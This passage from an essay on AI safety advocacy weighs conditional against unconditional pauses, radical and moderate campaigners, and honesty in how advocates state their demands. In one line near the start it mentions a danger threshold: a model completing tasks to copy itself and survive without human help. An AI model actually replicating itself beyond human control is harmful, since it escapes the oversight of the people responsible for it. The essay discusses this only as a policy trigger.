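Some people who would like AI development to slow down think an unconditional pause is bad politics, and many of them prefer a conditional one. Companies could continue until a model crossed a danger threshold in standard tests, such as completing 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. The developer would then have to stop until it could show that the risk was under control.

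A conditional pause doesn't require anyone to give up what they are doing now, and people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can all support it. It also gives safety researchers more time with powerful models. But it is hard to express as a slogan. One supporter of a conditional pause opposes mass campaigns for any kind of pause, arguing that the public would drop the conditions and companies would switch to safety work that merely looks good.

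Attaching conditions to a demand seems to make it more popular. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, far more voters agreed that companies must first show they can control smarter-than-human AI than preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards. But people can agree with a demand without being enthusiastic about it, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people".

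Conditions also need an outside enforcer, and the AI companies' own pledges to stop don't have one. A condition can amount to a halt in practice. If no developer can yet prove that a superintelligent system would be safe, a law requiring proof would keep them all from building one, and opponents will point this out.

Supporters of regulation sometimes point to housing. A 1947 British law required planning permission for most new building and has restricted construction for decades without a mass movement to ban houses. Critics reply that climate protest is a better comparison, because builders are far less powerful than AI companies and have no Chinese rivals. Britain legislated for net-zero emissions by 2050 after Extinction Rebellion demanded them by 2025, but the government had already asked its climate advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, about two weeks before the group's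 public launch.

### Do the two wings help each other?

Many people avoid choosing between the strategies by saying that each helps the other. A PauseAI volunteer described a pincer movement, in which radicals prepare an audience for moderates to persuade. Levin acknowledges that the best approach may include both, and thinks the Future of Life Institute and several quieter organisations probably all contributed to the EU's AI Act.

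The view that extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable is convenient because it lets everybody carry on as before. In Slow Boring, Yglesias suggests that this is much of the Overton window's appeal. Someone who wants a $15 minimum wage doesn't enjoy telling an ally that $50 is too much, and can use the Overton window as an excuse to say nothing. He proposes that readers ask themselves whether extremists on the other side ever make that side's other positions look moderate to them. To Yglesias, Donald Trump's flirtations with extreme racists made the whole administration look worse rather than making its immigration policies look moderate. American support for immigration had reached a record high by 2021.

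The test is useful but a little unfair, because Yglesias already disagreed with Trump and contrast should work mainly on people who are undecided. Hearing someone demand no regulation at all won't make a PauseAI member more open to light regulation, but it might have that effect on a senator with no settled view.

The division of labour between radicals and moderates also requires an audience that can tell them apart, which is harder when they share a funder. Supporters of conditional pauses also doubt that outside pressure helps insiders as much when the right policy is technical as when it is simple, such as larger cages for hens. A frightened government could respond with a popular but useless measure.

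### Moderates who keep quiet

Moderates are hard to distinguish from radicals if they secretly want the same thing. By late 2023, some advocates of strong rules were complaining that people kept telling them the pragmatists also supported strict regulation and would say so when the time was right. They came to think this reassurance was exaggerated. Leading scientists were already publicly warning of extinction, yet many pragmatists still dismissed ideas such as an international limit on computing power as unrealistic.

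Moderates could address the complaint while keeping their bills by adding a sentence such as "I would support a cap if we found a workable version". Officials can't weigh a halt properly if they don't know how many experts would consider it the ideal policy. Valentim's work on hidden support for the radical right describes a similar problem.

Some insiders have since spoken up, including Amodei and the other signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". But judging by Anthropic's draft bill, insiders' public statements have moved further than the laws their companies propose.

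Many moderates may also mean what they say. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on techniques for controlling AI, defends the role in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He spends his time persuading AI company staff to adopt cheap safety measures. They know the subject well, so they notice weak arguments and sometimes change his mind. Shlegeris thinks campaigners become careless because they mostly address people who can't check their claims and whose attention they must first attract. He also says campaigners rarely find out whether anyone acted on their advice, although ControlAI's counts of signatures and meetings are a partial exception.

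Shlegeris doesn't consider this a strong reason to think that the moderates' strategy is right, and he is excited about many radical projects. He also agrees that working with AI companies tends to make people too friendly towards them. Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing whatever sounds reasonable, and pointed to forecasts from the funder Open Philanthropy that had put human-level AI at around 2050. Another reader answered that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods. Both sides argue from personal experience, so the exchange is a better guide to each group's likely mistakes than to which group will win more laws.

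### Honesty and bargaining

Some of these choices are matters of honesty, and evidence about radical flanks can't settle them. Compare what a speaker wants with what the speaker asks for:

| Wants | Asks for | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| A halt | A halt | Yes |
| A halt | Audits, while saying openly that a halt would be better | Yes |
| A halt | Audits, presented as sufficient | No, this understates the demand |
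| Audits | Audits | Yes |
| Audits | A halt, to make audits look mild | No, this overstates the demand |

Advocates who believe a halt is necessary have reason to say so even if it makes audits slightly harder to pass, because officials need to know what informed people think and may be persuaded. For advocates who want only audits, the sole reason to demand a halt is to make audits look moderate by contrast, and the evidence that this works is too weak to justify the exaggeration. The tactic also works less well once people recognise it, as happened in the negotiation experiment with repeated bargaining.

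Yglesias's warning is mainly about this kind of exaggeration. He accepts that a legislator may introduce an ambitious bill and end up with a smaller one, but he thinks this works because the other side already accepts the underlying case and has specific objections to negotiate over. He writes that "nobody wants to bargain with people whose ideas don't make sense". He advises donors to fund people with good arguments, because nobody believes their own position is indefensible.

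Understatement has the same weakness as exaggeration because both depend on predicting how a large audience will react over several years. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticises people who say something weaker than they believe in order to make the subject normal, planning to reveal their real claim later, and compares this to "high-dimensional discourse chess". Researchers with controlled experiments can't yet agree on whether extreme demands have a positive effect, so a campaigner's private forecast deserves little trust.

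Advocates who hide their larger goals also give opponents a fair reason to accuse them of deception. Critics of SB 1047 said its supporters had disguised a plan to slow or stop AI. The Center for AI Safety could at least answer that it had published its views on extinction a year earlier. ControlAI faced a similar charge over its earlier campaign against deepfakes, which one critic suspected was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone.

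Alfour thinks anyone who fears extinction and works in AI policy has a duty to make that fear abundantly clear, not just to avoid deceiving people. This seems too strong for someone whose job is testing models for biological risks, and who would answer truthfully if asked. A person can believe in a halt and still choose to specialise in audits, as long as they are honest in what they claim about the audits.

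Radical demands can have costs even when they are sincere. Yudkowsky meant what he wrote about enforcing a treaty by force, and Levin still hears people use it against others. A sincere radical has good reason to choose words carefully and to explain how a proposal would work.

### What each side would have to show

To support her argument, Elmore would need cases in which a company or government made concessions to moderates because of a campaign for a pause. Documents or interviews in which officials said they had accepted testing to avoid something stricter would be strong evidence for it. Concessions that came only after accidents would count against it.

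Alfour and Soares need to show that frankness leads legislators to act despite political risk. Campaigners could test this in briefings if they varied frankness and the size of the request independently. One group of legislators would hear about extinction and another about narrower risks, and half of each group would be asked for a halt and the other half for audits. Campaigners would then track how the legislators voted on a binding law, especially when their party opposed it. If those who heard about extinction voted for audits more often, but the request for a halt made no difference, Soares would be right about candour, though Levin could still be right about demands.

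Levin claims that modest laws become stronger over time. Researchers could test this by listing every AI safety rule adopted since 2023 and recording whether governments later strengthened, weakened, repealed or overrode it. They would also need to check whether legislators used a weak law as an excuse to do nothing more. To show that radicals make it harder for moderates to succeed, Levin would need to find offices that would have accepted a moderate group's meeting or bill but refused because of a radical group's demand.

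Leicht would be right if a popular campaign produced a one-sided pause without the measures against catastrophe, or if organisations that joined the wider movement lost their influence over mainstream politicians. The bills of 2026 are early evidence, but none has become law. Supporters of a conditional pause have the simplest task. They need to find one developer that stopped at an agreed threshold and did not restart until outside testers were satisfied.
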